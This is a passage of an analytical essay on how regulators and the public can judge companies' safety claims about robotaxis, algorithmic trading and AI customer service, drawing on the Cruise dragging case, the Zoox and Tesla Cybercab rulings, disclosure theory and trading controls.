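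To judge whether a company has enough assistants, regulators need to know how often its cars ask for help. In early 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, for this number. All of them refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The refusals are a reason for some suspicion, because a low number would be good publicity. But a company might also keep a low number secret from its competitors.

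Markey's report also criticises Waymo for basing half of its assistants overseas, where they need a local driver's licence but not an American one. Signals take 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second is probably a minor problem for people who answer questions and don't steer, since reading a street scene takes much longer than that. It would matter more at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour and which gave no figure for its delays.

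A more reasonable concern is whether remote assistants know American traffic rules. But the report's main example of bad remote advice, a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus, appears to be the Austin incident, and the assistant in that case was in Michigan. Training and clear instructions may matter more than the assistant's location.

No US federal standard sets qualifications or response times for remote assistants, so each robotaxi company sets its own. These choices affect more people every year. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 cars.

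### Where the harm is visible

The profit motive protects the public best when harm is easy to see and the company has to pay for it. How far these conditions hold varies between the three industries and between kinds of harm within each.

| Harm | How visible is it? | Who bears it first? | What could the company lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures someone | Very: police and federal reports | Passengers and strangers | Compensation, permits and riders |
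| A robotaxi delays an ambulance | Less: the effect on the patient is hard to trace | The patient | Usually little |
| A trading firm's software goes wrong | Very: the firm sees its own losses | Mostly the firm | Its capital and its clients |
| Trading firms sell in a widespread crash | Barely: researchers need exchange records | Investors who have to sell | Very little |
| A bank fails to stop a fraud | Very: the customer reports missing money | The customer or the bank | Refunds and customers |
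| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Barely: each customer sees one case | The customer | A few refunds |

Trading firms have a strong reason to prevent a failure like Knight's, which could bankrupt them, but almost none to keep buying during a widespread crash, when the benefit goes to other investors. An outsider who knew how much a firm spent on preventing its own errors would still know little about how it would behave in a crash.

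The profit motive for safety is similarly uneven in customer service. Banks have a direct financial reason to stop fraud, which helps explain why fraud detection is the best-supported safety claim in the industry. Wrong answers cost companies much less. In the earlier example based on the Air Canada ruling, the airline paid only about 6 per cent of what its passengers lost. If correcting the error had cost 15 per cent of those losses, the airline would have lost money by fixing it, even though the correction would have saved passengers far more than it cost.

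Companies could have a reason to spend more on safety if customers left after getting bad answers. Klarna's decision to hire human agents again suggests that this pressure exists. But the pressure is weak when moving a bank account takes more effort than putting up with a wrong charge.

Robotaxi companies have the strongest incentive to prevent the harms that already appear in their published crash rates. They have less incentive to stop their cars from blocking ambulances or mishandling encounters with school buses, unless someone records the incident and a regulator acts on it. Austin's school district counted the buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally. Nobody had been measuring that risk before, and the count meant it could ruin Waymo's reputation in the city.

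## When does a company's own safety claim carry information?

Austin's school district could count how often Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses because the buses were its own. Usually only the company has the data, so everyone else has to decide how much to believe what it publishes. A safety claim carries information to the extent that a company with a safe product is more likely to make it than a company with an unsafe one.

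### How far a claim should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new automated system is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose also that the company would claim it was safer nine times in ten if that were true and eight times in ten if it were false, because its marketing department would want to promote the system either way. Out of 100 companies with safer systems and 100 without, 90 of the first group and 80 of the second would make the claim. If the company makes the claim, the reader's belief should therefore rise from 50 per cent to 90/170, or about 53 per cent.

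Now suppose an outside laboratory tests the system, and that safer systems pass nine times in ten while others pass one time in ten. Among the same 200 companies, 90 with safer systems and ten without would pass, so a pass raises the reader's belief that a system is safer to 90 per cent.

In this example, the reader would learn more from the company's silence than from its claim. Ten companies with safer systems and 20 without would say nothing, so silence should lower the reader's belief that the company's system is safer to 33 per cent.

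The laboratory's test loses much of its value if the company can repeat it in private and publish only a pass. With three independent attempts, a safer system would almost certainly pass at least once, but an unsafe one would also do so 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). A published pass would raise the reader's belief that the system is safer to only 79 per cent. With ten attempts, that figure would fall to 61 per cent.

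### Claims nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed person talking to a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. The informed person reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the decision-maker can learn.

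Suppose a city is deciding how many robotaxis to allow. The safe number could be anything from 0 to 100, and only the company knows it. The city wants to allow exactly that number, but the company always wants 10 more because extra cars bring in fares. The city can't trust an exact figure from the company, because the company would add 10 to it. If the city subtracted 10, the company would add 20.

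A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the company says only "few" or "many", which the city takes to mean 0 to 30 cars or 30 to 100. The city then allows the midpoint of that range, either 15 cars or 65. A company that could safely run 25 cars would like to run 35. It honestly says "few", because 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is. A company that could safely run 40 would like to run 50, so it honestly says "many".

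The company could credibly use three categories instead of two if it wanted only five extra cars, but nothing it said would be credible if it wanted 25 or more.

Elon Musk's statement that Tesla was "super paranoid about safety" before its Austin launch is weak evidence that the company was careful, since a careless company could have said the same. Such a statement is slightly stronger evidence when it comes from a company that would lose its permit after a bad crash, because that company's interests are closer to the public's.

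### When silence is bad news

Laws against fraud and false advertising limit what companies can say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that another branch of the theory assumes people can withhold information but can't lie. That branch began with two papers published in 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, the box must be empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with what they have heard, so the seller does best by revealing the exact number.

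The same thing could happen among five robotaxi companies whose injury rates are 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0 per cent below the human rate. If none of them publishes its rate, passengers expect each to be 40 per cent below, which is the average. The two safest companies therefore gain by publishing. Passengers then expect 20 per cent from the other three, so the company at 40 per cent publishes too, followed by the one at 20. The last company stays silent, and passengers can infer that its injury rate is no lower than the human rate. Grossman shows that even a monopolist, which has no rivals to be compared with, would have to disclose.

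Waymo publishes its driverless miles, while Tesla and Zoox do not. That isn't enough reason for passengers to assume the worst about Tesla and Zoox, because the argument for doing so depends on several assumptions that these companies don't fully meet.

Buyers can infer bad results from a company's silence only if they know that the company has measured its safety. Zoox may have driven too few miles to know how safe its cars are. If 60 companies are silent because they never measured their safety and 40 because their results were bad, a buyer who assumes that a silent company has bad results will be wrong 60 per cent of the time. This uncertainty also gives companies a reason not to measure. Uber had nobody responsible for estimating the risk of its test drives in 2018, so it had no estimate to disclose.

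Buyers must also be able to check the claim easily. Grossman contrasts a claim about the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A bank's claim that its chatbot keeps customers safe is more like the doctor's claim because it is hard to check.

Disclosure must do the company little harm. If answering Senator Markey's question about remote help would have revealed something useful to competitors, even the company that used remote help least had a reason to refuse.

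Buyers must be able to tell when a company has left something out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, finds that a salesman will disclose everything if the customer can detect any withholding. If the customer can absorb only a few of many facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sceptical customer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a bank measures its chatbot in 20 ways and publishes five results, the weakest of which is a 10 per cent improvement. Its customers should assume that the other 15 results improved by 10 per cent or less, and that some may have got worse.

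Finally, buyers have to be as sceptical as the theory assumes. A passenger who has never heard of driverless miles won't hold their absence against Tesla. When most customers are like this, a company with bad results does better by not disclosing them.

### Claims an unsafe company can't afford

A company can also support its claim by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that such a signal is convincing only if it costs a good candidate less than a bad one. In Spence's example, an employer can't tell workers worth 1 to it from workers worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

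Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get the schooling, because it would cost them 1.5 to earn an extra 1, but more productive workers will, because it costs them only 0.75. Employers can then identify the better workers by their schooling, even if it teaches them nothing. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work, so raising it from 1.5 to 1.9 would only waste the better workers' money.

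Spending a lot of money does not by itself make a company's safety claim convincing. A $50 million advertising campaign about safety, for example, costs the same whether or not the company's cars are safe.

Accepting liability costs an unsafe company more than it costs a safe one. Suppose a city requires robotaxi companies to pay $100,000 for every injury crash involving their cars, whoever is at fault. A fleet with 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would pay $70,000 per million miles, while a fleet with four would pay $400,000. If operating in the city is worth $200,000 per million miles, only the safer company would agree to the terms. But an unsafe start-up with almost no money might agree too, because it would go bankrupt before it paid much.

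Grossman recommends warranties for similar reasons. They work when quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see. A lawyer who can't prove competence to a client can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Similarly, a bank could promise to refund any charge a customer incurs by following its chatbot's advice. In Grossman's model, buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. The basic model leaves out the risk that a full warranty will make customers careless.

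These actions show what a company believes, but the company can be wrong. Knight Capital, for example, risked its own money on the trading software that nearly ruined it.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how much sponsors affect published results, because companies, governments and universities all pay for trials of similar products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review estimates that industry-sponsored studies find a product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). They also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), although the reviewers rated this evidence low in quality.

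The review has much less evidence on harms, which are closest to the safety claims in driving. Only four papers compared harms by sponsorship. The ratio was 1.37, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship might make results on harms look better, worse or no different.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. This avoids the problem that sponsored drugs might do well simply because companies pay for trials of better drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against its competitor Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

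Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. To correct for this, a reader would have to cut the sponsored figure by about a third (1 − 1/1.49). Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen patients or doses to favor their drugs. Most of the difference arose because sponsors' trials were more likely to be published if their drug had done well. The difference shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers in 2005 to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

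*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded entirely by industry (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80 per cent of trials funded jointly by industry and others. A favourable result is not very informative if sponsors nearly always get one. But the most cited trials are unusual, because striking successes attract citations and companies try not to pay for trials they expect to fail.

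None of these numbers can be used directly to discount companies' claims about automation. A drug is the same chemical whoever tests it, but only Waymo can run Waymo's cars, and it keeps changing their software. Robotaxi companies also have less freedom than drug companies to hide bad results, because federal rules make them report their crashes, but more freedom to choose what to compare those crashes with. The insurers' study found almost the same reduction in injury crashes as Waymo did. The close agreement was partly luck, but it gives no sign of a bias as large as the one Oostrom found in drug trials.

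AI customer service has no compulsory reports and no register of planned tests. A bank could measure its chatbot in ten ways and publish only the most favorable result, so the bias from selective reporting could easily be larger than in medicine.

### What the Cruise car did

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She was seriously injured.

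Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but mistook its collision with her for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The blog post *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* points out that Exponent concedes in its last sentence that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

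### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise met that day with NHTSA, the California DMV and the San Francisco mayor's office, among others. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer any questions. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

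That afternoon Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of a serious crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out everything the car did after it first stopped. Its ten-day report, filed on 11 October, also left this out. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November.

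Yet Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before filing the first report. This is the best evidence against a planned cover-up, since a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to hand over a recording of it. The video also played properly that afternoon for San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, whose officials saw the dragging and asked about it.

Cruise treated the press worse. Its first statement blamed the human driver, and the staff who issued it didn't yet know about the dragging. But when Cruise's leaders found out, they didn't correct the statement or give reporters the full video. During the night, a Cruise director had also made the government affairs team a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

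Cruise's leaders also faced a decision in which safety and revenue conflicted. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road. The chief executive and chief operating officer refused to do so, although they knew that one of their cars had driven on with a person underneath it and they did not yet have a fix.

The Cruise case shows how disclosure can fail even when the facts are easy to check. A buyer can see that a box of apples has no label, but Cruise's crash report looked complete, so someone who read only the report would have had no reason to ask whether the car had moved again. Because the form asked for post-crash details, omitting them made the report false, and the government could punish a false report.

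### The investigation Cruise paid for

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told regulators and the press. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In January 2024 it reported that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It also found that executives were fixated on correcting early news reports that the Cruise car had caused the crash.

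The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel also worked for General Motors. The law firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none from General Motors, even though it says Cruise finally told NHTSA about the dragging "at the urging of GM". Smith thinks Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally. He cites the company's decision not to update its press statement, and its communications chief's remark that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". In his view, the report's details support this conclusion, but the law firm softened it. He also criticises Cruise for blacking out much of Exponent's analysis, including the number of cameras on the car.

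The investigators did not interview the officials who attended the meetings, despite conflicting evidence about what those officials had seen. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that some of the Cruise staff who briefed regulators first learned of the dragging while watching the video with them. That would make a planned deception less likely, but Quinn Emanuel found that members of the briefing teams had been told about it beforehand.

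A law firm paid by Cruise had a reason to find that nobody intended to deceive. Suppose the firm would report this finding 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 50 per cent of the time if it were false. A reader who began with even odds should then be 64 per cent confident that there was no intent. The firm's damaging findings are more credible, because neither the firm nor Cruise had much reason to invent them. But they mostly blamed executives who had already left, which suited those who remained.

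Ten months later, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is a good reason to lower that 64 per cent considerably. It does not flatly contradict Quinn Emanuel, because an intent to influence an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive, and a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial.

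### What the omission cost

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 and required two years of extra reporting. Every 90 days, Cruise had to tell the agency how many miles its cars had driven in each zip code, what had changed in their software, which traffic laws they had broken and how they performed against the company's own safety benchmarks. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In the criminal case, Cruise was fined a further $500,000 and entered a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if it broke the terms.

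Cruise lost far more by taking its cars off the road than it did from the $2 million in fines. It halted its driverless cars nationwide, cancelled its plans to expand and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The omission probably contributed to that decision, since Cruise had lost a year while Waymo kept growing, but General Motors might have stopped anyway.

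It is hard to separate the consequences of the omission from those of the crash. California also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. Quinn Emanuel thought otherwise and called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound".

### Features of a more informative claim

A company's safety claim deserves more weight if it has some of these features:

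- The company would probably not have made the claim if it were false. Klarna's admission before its share sale that it had relied too heavily on AI is an example.
- The claim covers every mile, trade or customer in a stated period, and lists what it leaves out.
- Outsiders can compare it with records that the company doesn't control, such as police reports or an exchange's messages.
- The company chose the measure and promised to publish the result before it knew what the result would be.
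- It answers a specific question that somebody else wrote, so that an omission is easy to spot.
- The company would lose a great deal if the claim proved false, and has enough money to pay.

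## How should regulators discount industry safety claims?

A regulator that distrusts a safety claim can make the company produce better evidence, while a reader can only believe the claim less. The regulator can demand data, test the product independently, approve it in stages or punish false statements. Each of these takes time or money, and none catches everything.

Discounting a safety claim matters only if it changes the regulator's decision. Waymo's true injury rate on surface streets would have to be more than five times its reported rate to match that of human drivers, so a regulator could discount Waymo's figure heavily and still allow its cars on those streets. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers for freeways, so the regulator has to ask for one.

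### Zoox's exemption

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They don't need federal approval for a new design, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not how well software drives. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo needed no federal exemption to remove the driver. A company that also removes the controls may need one, because some of the standards require them.

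Amazon's Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel. Zoox self-certified the vehicle in 2022, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA questioned the certification, and after a standoff of about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox run demonstration rides on condition that it remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the federal standards, according to Just Auto. At the end of July 2026, Zoox won federal permission to charge fares.

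NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers. The agency judged Zoox's vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met the standards in full. The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

NHTSA also imposes conditions on Zoox, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, keep trained remote assistants available at all times and stay off the road in bad weather. NHTSA can widen these limits as the technology improves, or order every vehicle to stop. Zoox must also publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote staff in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026).

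Step-by-step approval can produce useful evidence quickly. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received the exemption. If each drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 5.25 million miles annually. It would have about 20 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate, and three or four at Waymo's rate. A year would therefore be enough to show whether the fleet had a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers, though comparing death rates would take far longer.

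The exemption does not mean NHTSA found that Zoox's software drives safely. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that it couldn't demand a higher level of safety in an exemption decision. The agency could compare the vehicle's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for whether the software would brake for a cyclist. Only the conditions attached to the exemption, such as the monthly reports and the ban on driving in bad weather, address how the software drives.

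### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla took the route that Zoox had abandoned and certified the Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles and will consider how much Tesla relied on its own decisions that some standards did not apply.

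Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Elon Musk can't collect his full pay award until Tesla has a million robotaxis in service, and at that rate it would take 400 years.

The hardest question is whether the brakes comply with the federal standard, which requires that the service brakes "be activated by means of a foot control". The Cybercab has no foot control, but Tesla maintains that the car complies with every applicable standard. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that does all the driving itself.

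This argument makes some sense, since a pedal is no use in a car with no driver. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly argued about Zoox's application that requirements for pedals and mirrors reflect an assumption that a human is in control, and don't define safety objectively.

Even a pointless rule applies until it is repealed. In June, Popa reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that NHTSA had proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving. When it opened the audit, NHTSA said that existing standards remained in force until it finished changing them. It had also granted Zoox an exemption from parts of the same brake standard. Zoox would not have needed the part covering pedals if that requirement had never applied to driverless cars.

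Tesla might instead have certified the car with temporary controls attached. Removing them later could violate the federal law against disabling required safety equipment, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA has asked whether Tesla used such controls but has not accused it of doing so.

The question was one of 21 in an order NHTSA issued on 10 September. Tesla had to answer under oath and hand over any evidence that the car did not comply, including results from tests it considered invalid. Requiring those results is a good remedy for selective reporting, because a company can't withhold a bad result by declaring the test faulty.

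Failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost Tesla up to $139 million, according to Lambert. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the company's $1.5 trillion value. Investors can impose a much larger cost. Stan reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) that Tesla's shares fell by about 6 per cent the day after the launch. At that valuation, the fall would be worth $90 billion. A disappointing update on the Cybercab contributed to the fall, so the audit explains only part of it.

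Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's questions and got until 30 October. Its public response was a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported this on 6 November, when NHTSA had not announced a conclusion. The agency can still read the answers, so the secrecy doesn't weaken its own check, but nobody else can check Tesla's reasoning or the agency's. Tesla may have good reason to hide engineering data from competitors, but its interpretation of the brake standard is a legal argument about a public rule.

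If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will learn that they are better off not applying for an exemption. Zoox waited about a year for its exemption and accepted a cap and monthly reports, while Tesla would face neither requirement. NHTSA could reduce this incentive by requiring the same reports from every fleet without manual controls, whether or not it has an exemption. Whatever the audit finds, passengers would not learn from it how well the Cybercab drives.

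### Crash reports without miles

NHTSA's main source of data on automated driving is the crash reports that companies must file under its 2021 Standing General Order. At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days. This deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens or a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, and only if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000.

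The amendment reduces paperwork and removes some of the trivial events that the insurers' researchers had to discard by hand. But it makes older and newer counts hard to compare. If 25 of a fleet's 100 yearly crashes cause only slight damage, its reported crashes will fall by a quarter without any change in its driving. The longer deadline also matters if a new fault is dangerous, because a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day will cover another 1.8 million miles in the four extra days.

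The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, although they could do so easily because every car already records it. NHTSA demanded it from Cruise in their 2024 settlement. If companies object that detailed mileage would show competitors where business is good, NHTSA could publish totals for each city after a few months' delay. The totals would have to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had covered roughly 700,000 paid miles by November 2025, but those trips had an employee on board.

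Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. As of February 2026, Tesla had done this for all its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo and Zoox let the public read theirs. Even complete crash reports would leave out cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything. If every fleet reported a short list of such violations along with its mileage, that would fill much of this gap.

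### A driving test for software

Crash rates are available only after a company's cars are on the road, but a driving test could catch bad software earlier. Henry Liu, the University of Michigan researcher who wanted controlled experiments on robotaxis, and his colleagues have proposed such a test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it on Autoware, an open-source program for automated driving.

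The first part resembles a human driving test. The researchers chose 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a car that cuts in, and simulated each in dozens of versions of varying difficulty. The software drove every version three times and failed a skill if it collided even once.

Autoware passed six of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79 per cent of attempts. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a similar weakness, so a test like this could have given Uber a warning before the crash.

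The second part measures how often the software crashes on whole trips through simulated traffic. Dangerous moments are so rare that an ordinary simulation would consist mostly of uneventful driving, so the researchers made them more common and then corrected for it. For example, if drivers normally swerve into the car's path once in 100,000 miles, the simulation might make them do it once in 100 miles. Each resulting crash would then count as a thousandth of a crash. The researchers also checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real drivers in Michigan (2.93 versus 3.00 crashes per million miles).

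In the test, Autoware had about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

This shows that the test can identify a very bad driver, but not that it can tell a robotaxi that is 80 per cent safer than a human from one that is 20 per cent safer. The researchers also say Autoware may not match commercial systems like Waymo's. They tested a Tesla with driver-assistance software on a real track, where it passed both skills they tried, but they meant this only to show that such testing was feasible.

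Regulators would need to set the pass mark carefully. The left-turn test had 273 attempts across 91 versions. If a single collision meant failure, software with a one in 1,000 chance of a collision on each attempt would fail the test about 24 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999²⁷³). Whether that standard is too strict depends on how rare the tested situations are on real roads.

The trial also covered only daylight, good weather and streets with a 30 mph speed limit, so it would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones. A regulator could add such scenarios after each new kind of incident. It would also need legal power to test the software that companies deploy, because a company could otherwise submit a version tuned for the test. The university that runs the test track might benefit if testing became compulsory, but a regulator could let several laboratories compete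 for the work.

### Britain's law and America's plans

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it for general use. The safety principles behind these decisions must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but nobody has a reliable crash rate for careful drivers, so officials will have to rely partly on judgement, and companies will have room to argue about what a careful driver would have done.

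The act also requires companies to share safety information with the regulator, and makes it a crime to give false or misleading information or leave out something relevant to safety. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These rules are meant to deter conduct like the omission in Cruise's crash report.

The act also limits marketing. Ministers can reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and companies may not advertise other vehicles in a way likely to make people think the vehicles can drive themselves. This protects drivers who might otherwise stop watching the road in a car that only assists with driving. It does less to stop companies from exaggerating the safety record of an authorised vehicle. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

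The United States has no comparable law. A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the BUILD 250 Act, would require makers of automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a similar one with a human driver. The safety case would have to describe the software, the conditions it can handle and how the company tested it. Baker Donelson judged in August 2026 that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

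NHTSA is working on standards for the driving itself. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to help develop them. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. That looks optimistic, because a three-year project announced in July 2026 would finish around July 2029.

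Meanwhile, NHTSA hopes to finish rewriting the old equipment standards within months, after which companies like Zoox may no longer need exemptions. Zoox's exemption requires monthly reports and lets NHTSA stop the fleet, but a company that needs no exemption would not have to accept those conditions. This could leave a gap of two years or more. The pedal rule is a poor safety rule for driverless cars, but it currently lets the agency demand better data. NHTSA should secure those data through another rule before it gives up the pedal rule.

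### Limits on trading programs

Trading regulators rely partly on limits that work whether or not they believe what a firm says about its software. The SEC's market access rule requires a broker that sends orders to an exchange to have automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must review these checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute in 2012, so a limit that stopped its orders after one minute would have prevented about 98 per cent of the loss.

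European Union law has more detailed rules on testing, and Britain has kept similar ones since leaving. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it cautiously, for example with a cap on the number or value of its orders. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. It must also assess its own controls every year, which again leaves the company judging its own work.

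Firms appear to comply unevenly. In a 2025 review of trading firms, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that some annual self-assessments lacked detail and that some compliance staff had too little technical knowledge to challenge the people running the algorithms.

A safety check that only warns can be overridden, as happened at Citigroup's London office in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion and overrode a pop-up warning. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but no limit rejected all of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The partial block still prevented a much larger accident, which a promise to be careful would not have done. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

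Such limits protect markets from mistakes, but they can't make a firm keep buying in a crash. They may even force a market maker to stop, once it has bought as many shares as its limit allows. EU law requires firms that use market-making algorithms to agree to quote prices for part of the trading day, but it suspends this duty in exceptional circumstances, including some periods of extreme volatility, when investors most need liquidity.

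### Judging a trading firm by its trades

A regulator that wants to know whether a firm supplies liquidity could study its trades instead of its software. *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) proposes a way to do this. A firm that tends to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall is consuming liquidity, because it competes with other traders who want to do the same. A firm that does the opposite is supplying it.

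The test measures the covariance between price changes and the firm's trades, which shows whether the two move together. A positive covariance means the firm is a net consumer, and a negative one means it is a net supplier. The regulator needs only the firm's trades and the prices, so the firm can't avoid the test by keeping its algorithm secret. The calculation is quick enough to run every day.

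An average over a whole day could still hide the behaviour that matters most. Suppose the price moves one cent up or down in each of 380 calm minutes, and a firm trades 100 shares in the opposite direction each time. Multiplying the price change by the trade gives −100 a minute, or −38,000 in all. The price then falls ten cents a minute for ten minutes while the firm sells 200 shares a minute, which adds 2,000 a minute, or 20,000 in all. The total for the day is −18,000, and the covariance is also negative if the rises and falls in the calm minutes balance out. The firm would count as a supplier of liquidity even though it sold throughout the crash.

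The French market makers that joined the selling in widespread falls could have passed in the same way. A regulator should therefore calculate the figure separately for minutes when many shares are falling together. It would need a record of many such falls, because a firm could look bad in one by chance.

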